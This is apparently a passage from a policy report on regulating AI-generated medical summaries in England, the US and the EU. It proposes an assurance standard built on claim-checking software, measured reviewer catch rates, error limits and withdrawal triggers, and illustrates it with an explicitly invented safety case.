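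The hospital must also carry out any safeguards the manufacturer passes on to it. For summaries, the main safeguard is usually clinician review, and the joint letter makes users responsible for checking AI output before relying on it. Review is a weak safeguard against errors that look normal, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations that clinicians mostly missed in the trial of emergency discharge papers. A safety case that relies on review without measuring how many errors reviewers catch could greatly understate the remaining risk.

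Neither standard contains an error limit. The manufacturer and the hospital each set their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually with a risk matrix. NHS England's scribing guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers for their error and omission rates, and to monitor the product with data the supplier did not collect. It suggests that supplier contracts require the system to be available 99.9% of the time, but leaves hospitals to choose their own accuracy targets.

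Outside checks are also limited. NHS England keeps a registry of AI scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

NHS England's documents differ on whether the standards are compulsory. NHS England calls them mandatory, and its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is a legal requirement. Yet the background document for its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty, under which health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since strengthened the law. Since July 2025 new information standards can carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. The duty will apply to these two standards only once NHS England revises them. In the meantime,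 a supplier without a safety case will struggle to sell to the NHS because hospitals ask for one before buying.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before today's language models existed. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, safety officers and care providers all identified AI as a gap and wanted stronger enforcement. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England has not yet decided what to change. In the consultation, NHS England asked whether its implementation guidance should extend to AI and whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements. None of the 41 questions was about whether to set a maximum error rate, although respondents could suggest missing requirements in answer to one of them.

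### Who decides what risk is acceptable under ISO 14971

Manufacturers of medical devices in Britain and most other countries follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. They list the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of the harm from each, and compare the results with criteria they set in advance. They reduce the risks that are too high, judge whether the total remaining risk is acceptable, and revise their estimates once people are using the product.

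The probability of harm often combines the chance that someone ends up in a dangerous situation with the chance that the situation then causes an injury. In the earlier worked example, the first was one in 10,000 summaries and the second was 5%, which gives one injury per 200,000 summaries.

ISO 14971 leaves each manufacturer to decide whether a risk, such as one injury per 200,000 summaries, is acceptable. The manufacturer's top management sets the policy for these decisions, taking into account the law, the state of the art and the known concerns of people affected. Two companies with the same product could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both comply. A company may accept a risk that exceeds its own criteria if it cannot practicably reduce the risk further and shows that the benefits outweigh it.

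The standard requires companies to try first to design the hazard out, then to add protective measures, and to rely on warnings only as a last resort. If a summary might give a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, software that blocks any dose that isn't in the trial report is much better than a notice that AI can make mistakes. The MHRA expects companies to follow the same order.

Hospitals see less of a device maker's risk management work under ISO 14971 than they would under the NHS standards. The device maker has to disclose the risks that remain, but it can keep the rest of its ISO 14971 file private. Under the NHS standard DCB0129, it must share its safety case report.

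### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

US law exempts many clinician evidence tools from device regulation on the assumption that clinicians can check the answers. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and, according to Chen (2026), who edits a guide to device regulation, replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

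1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses information about a patient or other medical information, such as peer-reviewed studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, for example with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

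A tool that summarises trials for doctors can easily meet the first three criteria, since the law mentions peer-reviewed studies. Links to sources help it meet the fourth. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA also recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

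The fourth criterion concerns only whether clinicians can review the basis for an answer. Suppose a tool answers a question about the example trial without mentioning the bleeding but links to the full report. A doctor could find the bleeding figures there, so the link helps the tool meet the criterion. But a busy doctor with no reason to suspect an omission is unlikely to open the report.

There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. The FDA does not approve textbooks or journal articles, which also contain errors, and a summary that links to its sources is easier to check than a textbook. This argument is stronger for general questions than for questions about a particular patient, where the answer may determine treatment within minutes. The FDA has treated software for urgent decisions more strictly because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review the evidence.

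The FDA's main change in 2026 concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The agency now says it will exercise *enforcement discretion* when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, meaning it does not intend to apply the device rules even though they may cover the product. One of its examples, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is software that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation for a clinician to review.

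Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) plays down the idea that the revision fundamentally deregulates the software, because many of the old policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without public comment. They also point out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the head of the FDA presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

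Software that meets the four criteria needs no FDA review before sale, and the FDA sets no error limit for it. The agency has little experience with AI-generated text in products it does regulate. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices, and it received more than 500. Its discussion paper suggests scoring a product on its clinical significance and on how independently it acts, with "non-directive information" at the low end of the independence scale, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A plain trial summary would probably belong there. The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, in which a product would first pass benchmark tests and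 then be shown to work in clinical use, as Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes. The paper is not draft guidance, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not set expectations for evidence.

### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that shows its sources. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that the maker intends for a medical purpose, and official guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for information, or that does not serve individual patients. A searchable library of trial reports is therefore not a device, but a tool that applies those trials to a particular patient probably is. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software which used a patient's data to detect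 contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses was a device, even though it did not act on the body.

The consequences are greater than in Britain. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so an outside organisation called a notified body must assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in Class III, the highest class. The maker needs a clinical evaluation, a risk management system and a plan for monitoring the product in use. The maker must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the law sets no numerical limit.

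The AI Act of 2024 will add to these duties. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. Its provider must test its accuracy, state the accuracy level in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it and are made aware of automation bias. The provider chooses which measure of accuracy to report. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum rate of wrong summaries.

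These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as their start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to that date in May 2026. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which these duties apply directly.

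Some simpler duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers cannot tell from this label whether the bleeding figures are missing.

### Lay summaries of trial results

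European law specifies what summaries of drug trial results must contain. The Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, which has applied since January 2022, normally requires the sponsor of a drug trial in the EU to submit a summary within a year of the trial's end, whether or not the drug worked. The summary must come with a version that laypeople can understand.

The lay version must cover ten items, including who took part, the inclusion and exclusion criteria, the drugs studied, the overall results, and the side effects with their frequency. A lay summary of the example trial would have to say that people with kidney disease were excluded and how often major bleeding occurred. "The drug may cause bleeding" would not be enough, because it gives no frequency. These requirements address two of the most dangerous omissions in the worked examples.

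The sponsor is responsible for the summary whether a person or a language model drafts it. But the regulation sets no error limit and does not require the sponsor to have an independent expert compare the text with the trial report. A sponsor could also report every required item and still mislead readers by describing the benefit only in relative terms, such as "a quarter fewer heart attacks".

The duty does not cover summaries of the trial by anyone else. If a patient pastes the same results into a chatbot and the answer leaves out the side effects, the chatbot's developer has not broken this law. US law requires researchers to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, but it does not require a plain-language version.

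### Voluntary quality marks

Publishers of health information can also apply for a quality mark. The best-known international one was the HONcode, which the Health On the Net Foundation in Switzerland ran from 1996 to 2022. Certified websites had to name their authors, cite sources, disclose their funding and separate advertising from editorial content. In the UK, the Patient Information Forum has awarded the PIF TICK since 2020. To qualify, an organisation's process for producing health information must meet criteria that include using sound evidence and involving patients.

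Such marks suit leaflets and web pages, which people write, review and update on a schedule. But software writes a search overview at the moment of the search. Marks on the sources do not guarantee that the overview is accurate, because the software may combine three pages from certified publishers into a false statement that none of those publishers has seen.

Researchers and publishers also use scoring tools such as DISCERN, a set of 16 questions about written information on treatments. The questions cover, for example, whether a text describes the benefits and risks of each treatment and what would happen without treatment. Someone using them would notice if a summary left out the bleeding. But DISCERN's designers meant it to work for readers who don't know the subject, so it does not test whether the description of a risk is correct. A summary of the example trial that reported a fall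 in major bleeding from 2% to 1% could score as well as one with the right result.

None of these schemes sets a maximum rate of factual errors. They are also voluntary, so a company whose product would do badly does not have to take part.

### Three products under the rules

The regimes often treat the same product differently. The table assumes that each product does only what its maker advertises.

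| Product | England | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician evidence tool | Probably not a device if it gives only reference information; safety cases if an NHS hospital deploys it | Not a device if it meets the four criteria | Probably a device if it applies evidence to individual patients |
| Search overview | Not a device; no safety case | Not a device if it gives only general information | Not a device, but the largest search engines must assess risks to public health |
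| Summary of hospital records | Not a device if it only summarises; safety cases from the manufacturer and the hospital | Usually no FDA review | Depends on the maker's stated purpose |

A doctor might ask an *evidence tool* whether the drug in the example trial suits a patient who once had a bleeding ulcer. In the United States, the company can give a direct recommendation without FDA review if the doctor can examine the basis for it. Giving the tool access to the patient's record would not necessarily end this exemption, because the second criterion allows software to analyse patient information. In the EU, the same answer would probably make the tool a device that needs outside assessment. In Britain, a recommendation could mean the tool is regulated as a device instead of being treated as reference information.

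Which standards apply also depends on how the doctor gets access to the tool. If an NHS hospital builds it into its record system, both DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply. If the doctor opens it on a personal phone, no organisation has deployed it, so there may be no safety case for that use, even though the patient's risk is much the same.

A *search overview* faces the fewest safety requirements of the three products, although it can reach many more people than the other two and patients can act on it without anyone with medical training seeing it first. A general search engine has no stated medical purpose, so an overview that tells people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fat is not a medical device in any of the three places. The American exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals, but the FDA does not treat general patient education as a device either. After The Guardian's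 investigation, Google itself decided which overviews to remove.

The EU comes closest to regulating this case. Its Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, including Google's, to assess and reduce serious risks to public health from their services, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty concerns risks across the whole service, so one wrong overview would not necessarily breach it. In Britain, the minutes of the National AI Commission record a discussion of how to oversee direct-to-consumer AI products after release. The MHRA already considers that even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put a device for laypeople in Class IIa, so a search company that began to offer diagnoses could face that classification.

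England scrutinises a *summary of hospital records* most closely, although the MHRA does not consider it a device if it only summarises. The manufacturer and the hospital must each examine how it could harm patients and have a named clinical safety officer approve the result. In the United States, the radiology example suggests that the FDA would not enforce device rules even against some summaries that include a recommendation. The EU position is less certain, because condensing a record goes beyond storing or searching it but may not have a medical purpose of its own.

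A product's status can also change after a hospital buys it. If an update adds suggested diagnoses to the summaries, the tool becomes a medical device in Britain, and the manufacturer must meet the device rules before offering that feature. The joint letter therefore tells NHS boards to review any change in what a product does. A hospital that skips this review could end up using an uncertified medical device.

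## What an assurance standard for medical information could require

An *assurance standard* is a set of requirements that a product must meet before and during use, and the evidence its developer must provide. Current laws set no maximum error rate for AI-written medical summaries, so a standard would need to set one and explain how to test it. Researchers and companies have proposed parts of a standard, but anyone writing a complete one would have to infer the rest from research on errors.

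### Proposals so far

In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, who teaches epidemiology at the University of Maryland, warned in JAMA that FDA safeguards did not clearly cover AI summaries of patient records, EHRIntelligence reported. The JAMA article also called for testing standards and more explicit regulation, according to This Week Health's *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (2024).

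In October 2024, Obika, Kelly and colleagues at Google published an early set of principles, *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI*, using Google's medical language model, MedLM, as their example. They propose that developers build on existing safety standards and guidance, and add new methods for hazards specific to language models. For instance, a developer could keep the kind of hazard log that the NHS requires and add an entry for a model that gives two different summaries of the same trial. Obika and colleagues concluded that risk management was essential for protecting patients. However, existing standards let each company decide which risks are acceptable, so building on them does not by itself set an error limit.

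The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) warns that algorithms can fail suddenly. It treats federal documents, including a 2023 presidential order on AI, as a foundation for consistent governance. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a standard that relied on it would have lost part of its basis.

Peng and Feng (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *When fluency outpaces provenance*. They want health answers to link each important claim to its source and show a history of corrections, with stronger safeguards where the possible harm is greater. They state that nobody has yet tested the scheme as a whole.

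In the table, "published" marks a requirement that researchers or a company have proposed, and "inferred" marks one that follows from the evidence about errors.

| Requirement | Error it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | | |
| Stated use and audience | A summary meant for pharmacists misleads a patient | Published |
| Fixed content for trial summaries | The summary leaves out bleeding, or gives only relative figures | Inferred, extending European rules for lay summaries |
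| Link from each claim to a passage | Unsupported or overstated claims | Published |
| Release limits by severity | A good average hides fatal errors | Severity levels published, numerical limits inferred |
| Independent testing | A developer overlooks or plays down its own errors | Testing published, outside testers inferred |
| **In use** | | |
| Human review with a measured catch rate | Reviewers approve plausible mistakes | Review published, measurement inferred |
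| Incident reporting | The same error recurs and nobody connects the cases | Published |
| Screening of sources | Summaries of retracted or unreliable research | Inferred |
| Correction of readers | People keep acting on a summary that was wrong | Correction history published, contacting readers inferred |
| Triggers for withdrawal | An update makes the product worse | Inferred |

### A stated use and audience

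A developer cannot judge how dangerous an error in a summary is without knowing who will read the summary. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, an analysis of European device law, argues that risk management will be incomplete if a provider cannot define an intended use and keep it up to date. The provider may then overestimate some hazards and underestimate others.

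Google's *MedLM model card*, for example, states a narrow use. It prohibits direct use by patients and describes the product as a tool for people with a high degree of healthcare expertise. Google also tells customers they must always review MedLM's summaries independently. Google's search overviews, by contrast, give medical summaries directly to the public.

A written restriction does not stop a patient from opening a tool, so a standard should also require a technical control. OpenEvidence, for example, already verifies its users' professional status. The main drawback is a smaller market, because a developer would have to repeat the risk assessment before offering the tool to a new audience.

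### Fixed content for trial summaries

A standard could require every trial summary to state the population, the treatment and comparison, the main benefit and serious harms in absolute numbers, their confidence intervals, and the trial's main limits. For the example trial, this is enough:

"In adults without kidney disease, 5 mg a day for two years reduced heart attacks from 80 to 60 per 1,000 people compared with placebo (95% confidence interval 4 to 36 fewer). Major bleeding rose from 10 to 20 per 1,000 (2 to 18 more). There was no clear difference in deaths (14 fewer to 10 more). The trial did not test other doses or compare the drug with other treatments."

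The intervals here are for the difference in absolute risk. For heart attacks, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/2,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/2,000) = 0.0081. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.016, so the reduction is 20 per 1,000, plus or minus 16.

European law already requires lay summaries to describe who took part and how often side effects occurred. The trial newsletter's summaries also became much more accurate when the prompt listed the facts to report, which is some evidence that a fixed list works. The list adds little reading, as the example is only about 70 words.

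A model may invent a fact to fill a required field, so the standard should let it write "not reported", and software should withhold any summary with an empty field. A patient version could leave out most of the intervals but not the bleeding figures.

### A link from each claim to its passage

Chatbots often give no references unless a user asks for them, and some of those they do give are invented or wrong, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The SourceCheckup project tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. Peng and Feng report that valid links did not guarantee full support, even when the models had searched for sources before answering.

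A link should lead to the passage that supports the claim, not just to the paper. The technology for this exists but is imperfect. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to find the guideline passage behind each claim in a set of answers about cancer. Its first choice was right 75% of the time, so a product that showed only that choice would link to the wrong passage for one claim in four. The right passage was among its top three choices 91.9% of the time.

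Links also help only readers who follow them. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors described checking AI output by gut feeling, rereading it, questioning the model further, or looking at which sources it had used. A doctor who recognises a reputable journal may not read the cited passage. Peng and Feng warn that when checking takes much effort, people may stop simply because citations are present. UroBot, a urology chatbot described in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), reduces that effort by showing previews of its source text.

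### How automatic claim checking works

Software can check the links before anyone sees the summary. For example, a model might write, "In adults, 5 mg a day reduced heart attacks from 8% to 6% and prevented strokes."

The checker first splits the sentence into four true-or-false claims: the participants were adults, the dose was 5 mg a day, heart attacks fell from 8% to 6%, and the drug prevented strokes. It then searches the trial report for the passages closest in meaning to each claim. A language model compares each claim with its passages and classifies it as supported or unsupported. The first three claims pass, but the fourth fails because the report has no results on strokes.

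The product can then block the summary, flag the claim for a person, or have the model rewrite it. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a rewriting loop for summaries of hospital records. A detector marks unsupported text and the model revises only those parts. These steps repeat until the detector finds nothing or the loop reaches a fixed limit. The paper also describes using the detector's feedback to train models to prefer faithful summaries.

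In the example, the checker would not detect that the summary lacks "without kidney disease", because the claim that the participants were adults is true. Splitting text into claims can also create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence that listed several tests and then several conditions those tests had ruled out. The software turned part of it into a claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot show.

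### How well the checkers perform

VeriFact compares statements about a patient with the patient's hospital records. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method for training models to grade the risk of errors in medical text. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to count unsupported facts in summaries of consultations. Vladika and colleagues' checker compares answers with clinical guidelines. None of these studies examined trial summaries.

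| Study | Text checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | AI summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays | 88.8% agreement with clinicians' consensus on single claims |
| Aali and colleagues | 840 AI-written texts, such as radiology summaries and answers about medicines | GPT-4o caught 83.5% of unsafe texts and passed 86.1% of safe ones |
| Vladika and colleagues | Answers about cancer and neurology | GPT-4o caught 46% to 78% of false claims |
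| BN and colleagues | AI summaries of consultations | Correlation of at most 0.37 between a checker's result and the number of errors |

It is unclear whether VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, as Chung and colleagues suggest. They compare its agreement with the clinicians' consensus, which was up to 92.7% for whole sentences, with clinicians' agreement with one another, which was at most 88.5% for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact reached 88.8%. An individual clinician would probably also agree more often with the consensus than with another clinician. Most of the AI-written statements were supported, so even a checker that approved everything would have had high agreement with the consensus.

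VeriFact has two other limits that its developers acknowledge. It cannot detect omissions, and it treats whatever is in the record as true.

The MedVAL results can be used to estimate how much expert time an automated checker could save. More than half of the texts in the test set were unsafe, because models had been asked to introduce errors. Suppose instead that 1% of a product's summaries are unsafe and GPT-4o performs as well as it did in the test. Among 10,000 summaries, it would flag about 84 of the 100 unsafe ones and 1,376 of the 9,900 safe ones. Experts who spent ten minutes on each flagged summary would need about 243 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to review all 10,000. If they caught every error in the flagged summaries, the share of unsafe summaries reaching readers would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. Those remaining summaries may contain the errors that are hardest to notice.

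Average scores can be misleading when choosing a checker. MedVAL training greatly improved small models. It raised the share of unsafe texts that one version of Llama caught from 8.6% to 91.9%, though the trained model passed only 56% of safe texts. With the same training, GPT-4o passed more safe texts (90.6%, up from 86.1%) but caught fewer unsafe ones (79.2%, down from 83.5%). A standard should therefore set a minimum for the share of unsafe texts a checker catches, not for its overall accuracy.

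Vladika and colleagues report detecting up to 80% of hallucinations, but that result comes from one model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions the researchers had used to refine their prompts. GPT-4o detected 38% in a separate test set and 25% in real cases that cancer specialists had discussed. Only about 1% of the roughly 500 claims in the real cases were hallucinations, so the 25% is based on a handful of errors.

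Their checker also rewrote the claims it considered false, which improved the answers in 20 of the 40 real cases and made three worse. When the checker wrongly marked a true claim as false in these cases, the rewrite introduced an error 17% of the time. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) as writing the first answer. With current Gemini models, asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer worked about as well. For high-risk claims, flagging an error for a person seems safer than letting software rewrite it without human review.

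BN and colleagues, who work for Amazon, report the least encouraging results. They removed facts from transcripts of consultations but left the summaries unchanged, so each summary contained a known number of unsupported facts. One existing checker, FENICE, had a correlation of 0.45 with the number of these planted errors but only 0.10 with the number of natural errors, which models had made on their own. Methods that extracted facts from the transcript and the summary and compared them did better, with correlations of up to 0.37 for natural errors. Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation (0.37² ≈ 0.14). The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may do better, but developers should test a checker on natural errors as well as planted ones.

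The fixed content list could fill the biggest gap if a second check searched the summary for every required item. This is an inference from similar methods that improved detection of omissions in clinical notes.

### Release limits and independent testing

Aali and colleagues link the severity of a text's errors to how much work it needs from an expert. Their physicians defined four levels of risk. Text at level 1 needs no expert review, at level 2 review is optional, at level 3 it is required, and at level 4 an expert must rewrite the text. Several physicians who graded the same texts agreed closely (0.848, where 1 is perfect). The researchers had produced texts to cover the whole range of risk, which makes agreement easier, but the result suggests that graders can apply a short scale consistently.

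These levels apply to individual texts, so a rule for releasing a product also needs to limit how often errors occur. For illustration, a standard might allow level 4 errors in at most one summary per 1,000 and level 3 errors in at most one per 100, with lower limits for products that have millions of readers.

Someone other than the developer should run the test. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, a review of 30 such studies found that only two had tested a system on data from outside institutions or populations, and only one had analysed the risks to patients. The main obstacle is cost. *MedRiskEval* (2025) points out that searching for dangerous answers on a large scale is expensive because judging medical harm takes experts. The clinicians who labelled VeriFact's 13,290 test statements spent 1,618 hours doing so, or about two and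 a half minutes per judgement.

Companies could share this cost. An independent body could keep a secret collection of trials with expert answer keys and test every product on it. The body would have to add new trials regularly, because a model may have learned the results of older ones in training.

Publishing the test results helps buyers but cannot replace a limit. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians information about the quality of a model that predicted cancer outcomes. The physicians then considered the model more reliable, but most could not describe how it had been validated.

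### Human review that demonstrably works

*Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, by Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), describes a strict form of review at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. A language model writes a plain-language document for each patient who goes home. The treating physician compares it with the discharge report and a transcript of the discharge interview, then rates it suitable, suitable with minor corrections, or not suitable. Patients never receive documents rated not suitable. The study began collecting data in May 2026 and plans to enrol 200 patients. It should show how often physicians withhold a document and how much work the review takes. However, its main measure of safety is the physicians' ratings, which cannot include errors the physicians fail to notice.

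Specialists reviewing simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients found an average of 47.8% of the errors researchers had inserted, according to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%. The models may do less well on naturally occurring errors, as the checkers in Amazon's study did, but the result is still a good reason to run an automatic check before the human one.

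A standard should count human review as a safeguard only to the extent that the developer has measured how many errors it catches. If reviewers catch 48% of severe errors, the developer can claim at most a 48% reduction in the safety case. The developer could keep measuring this rate by planting errors in some summaries, provided that software stops those summaries from reaching readers. If reviewers catch very few errors, their time would be better spent on flagged summaries or on the types of error they detect well.

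### Incident reports and unreliable sources

Once a product is in use, people need a way to report errors. Peng and Feng support incident reports that record the model version and the circumstances. A useful report would also contain the question, the full answer and the sources, since the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could not find out what ChatGPT had told him. Keeping this information puts privacy at risk, because a record of someone's questions can reveal an illness. The product could delete the records after a fixed period unless someone reports a problem.

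Because few people will report a missing side effect or an overstated benefit, experts would also have to read a random sample of summaries every month.

The sources need monitoring as well. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* found that 72.7% of 3,081 citations in Microsoft Copilot's answers about dietary supplements led to sources it classed as unverified. Most of these were unregulated medical websites, such as blogs. The "verified" sources included Wikipedia and manufacturers' websites, so not all of them would be suitable for a summary of treatment evidence either.

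Restricting a product to journal sources would help but would not be enough. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that an audit in The Lancet found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 of 2.5 million biomedical papers, or about one paper in 890. The rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. A fake reference is a reason to look at a paper more closely, though it does not prove that the paper's results are false.

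A standard could require an approved library of sources and a daily check for retractions. When a journal retracted a trial, the product would withdraw every summary based on it. Models cannot be relied on to spot retractions unaided, since they failed to recognise most of the retracted articles in an earlier test. Maintaining the library would take work, and the product would cover rare diseases less fully because good trials of them are scarce.

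### Correcting readers and withdrawing a product

Correcting a summary does not undo its effect on people who have already read it. Peng and Feng propose that products show what changed, when and why. They note that old answers remain in screenshots and copied text, and that people may keep believing misinformation after it is corrected. They treat the benefit of visible corrections as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

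A tool with registered users could also contact everyone who saw a seriously wrong summary. If a summary of the example trial had left out the bleeding, the message should give the correct figures and suggest which patients to review first, such as those who have had a bleeding ulcer. A message that only announced a "serious bleeding risk" could lead people to stop a drug that was helping them. Developers should reserve these messages for severe errors, because clinicians who receive too many will ignore them. A search engine often cannot identify its readers, so it could show the correction only to people who searched again.

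The standard should also specify in advance when a developer must withdraw a product, since a company that decides afterwards has a financial reason to wait. For example, if the limit were one severe error per 1,000 summaries, experts could read 1,000 random summaries each month, which would take them about 167 hours, and the developer would withdraw the product if they found four or more severe errors. A product that averages 0.3 severe errors per 1,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of being withdrawn by mistake in a year. If an update raised the rate to five per 1,000, the check would have a 73% chance of catching it in the first month and a 93% chance within two months. A product exactly at the limit would have a 21% chance of withdrawal each year, so developers would have a reason to stay well below it.

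These figures assume that errors are independent and that the experts notice them all. Some failures should trigger immediate withdrawal even if they occur only once. If a summary with a dose of 50 mg reaches readers despite software that should have blocked it, the safeguard doesn't work, and the safety case no longer holds.

### A one-page safety case

A safety case brings the requirements together for one product and one use. This one is for an invented tool that summarises trials such as the example trial, and all the test results are also invented.

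| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool is acceptably safe for summarising single randomised drug trials for doctors and pharmacists |
| Not covered | Use by patients, comparisons between drugs, advice about individual patients |
| Source | The full trial report, with a daily check for retractions |
| Limits | Errors that could kill or permanently injure: at most 1 in 1,000 summaries. Errors that could cause temporary harm: at most 1 in 100 |
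| Hazard: 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Software compares the dose with the one the trial tested, and blocks a mismatch |
| Hazard: bleeding or kidney exclusion left out | Software withholds a summary that lacks a required item |
| Hazard: benefit overstated | The summary must give absolute numbers, and each claim links to its passage |
| Independent test | Experts read one summary of each of 10,000 trials. They found 3 errors in the more severe class and 62 in the other, and caught 90% of planted errors |
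| Result | With 95% confidence, at most 0.86 per 1,000 and 8.5 per 1,000, so both are within the limits |
| Expected harm | Fewer than one serious injury a year from 200,000 summaries |
| Monitoring | Experts check 1,000 summaries a month. Four errors in the more severe class trigger withdrawal. Readers of a seriously wrong summary receive a correction |
| Validity | This version only, approved by a named clinical safety officer |

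If a test of 10,000 summaries finds three errors in the more severe class, the 95% upper bound is 7.75 errors, or 0.775 per 1,000 summaries. Dividing by 0.90 to allow for errors the experts missed raises this to 0.86 per 1,000. At that rate, 200,000 summaries a year would contain 172 such errors. Under the shares assumed in the earlier example (0.5 not caught, 0.2 of those acted on and 0.05 of those leading to injury), these errors would cause 0.86 injuries a year.

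An outside reviewer should challenge those three assumptions first, because they aren't based on measurements. If each share were twice as high, the tool would cause about seven injuries a year. The reviewer should also ask how the software identifies the tested dose. Trial reports often mention other doses from earlier research, so a check that only searched the report for "50 mg" could approve the wrong dose.

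### Objections to strict standards

Strict rules could delay tools that prevent injuries. In the earlier worked example, a system prevented 100 injuries a year and caused 50, so a three-month delay for testing would lead to a net increase of about 12 injuries. But if the true rate of severe error were three times as high as the developer believed, the system would cause 150 injuries a year and prevent 100. If nobody would otherwise have discovered this for a year, a test that kept the system off the market would avoid a net 50 injuries. On these numbers, testing is worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-five chance that the error rate is that high.

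The case for testing is therefore strong for a new type of product and weaker for a small update to one with a good record. A standard could require only a quick retest after minor changes, and allow a supervised pilot while the full test is under way. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* adds that if companies release health technology too early, they may lose trust that is very hard to regain. Hospitals' trust may be that hard to regain, but the public seems more forgiving. Google's overviews had more users in June 2026 than in mid-2025, despite The Guardian's investigation in between.

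Developers might also respond to strict limits by making summaries too cautious to be useful. This is a real danger, since a prompt against overconfidence eliminated most of Gemini 3.5 Flash's correct diagnoses. A standard can discourage this by counting omissions and unnecessary refusals as failures. Fact-checking does not have to make answers vague. When Vladika and colleagues had an AI judge score GPT-4o's answers before and after fact-checking, completeness fell from 93 to 92 out of 100 and clarity from 87 to 86. Requiring numbers also reduces the need for hedging, because "10 more major bleeds per 1,000 people" is more cautious and more useful than "may cause bleeding".

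The hardest objection to answer is that people who find an approved tool slow, expensive or restrictive will use an ordinary chatbot instead. Suppose a standard would cut the share of a tool's summaries that contain a severe error from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the chatbot's rate is 0.3%. The standard would reduce the total number of severe errors if fewer than half of the tool's users switched to the chatbot, but increase it if more than half did.

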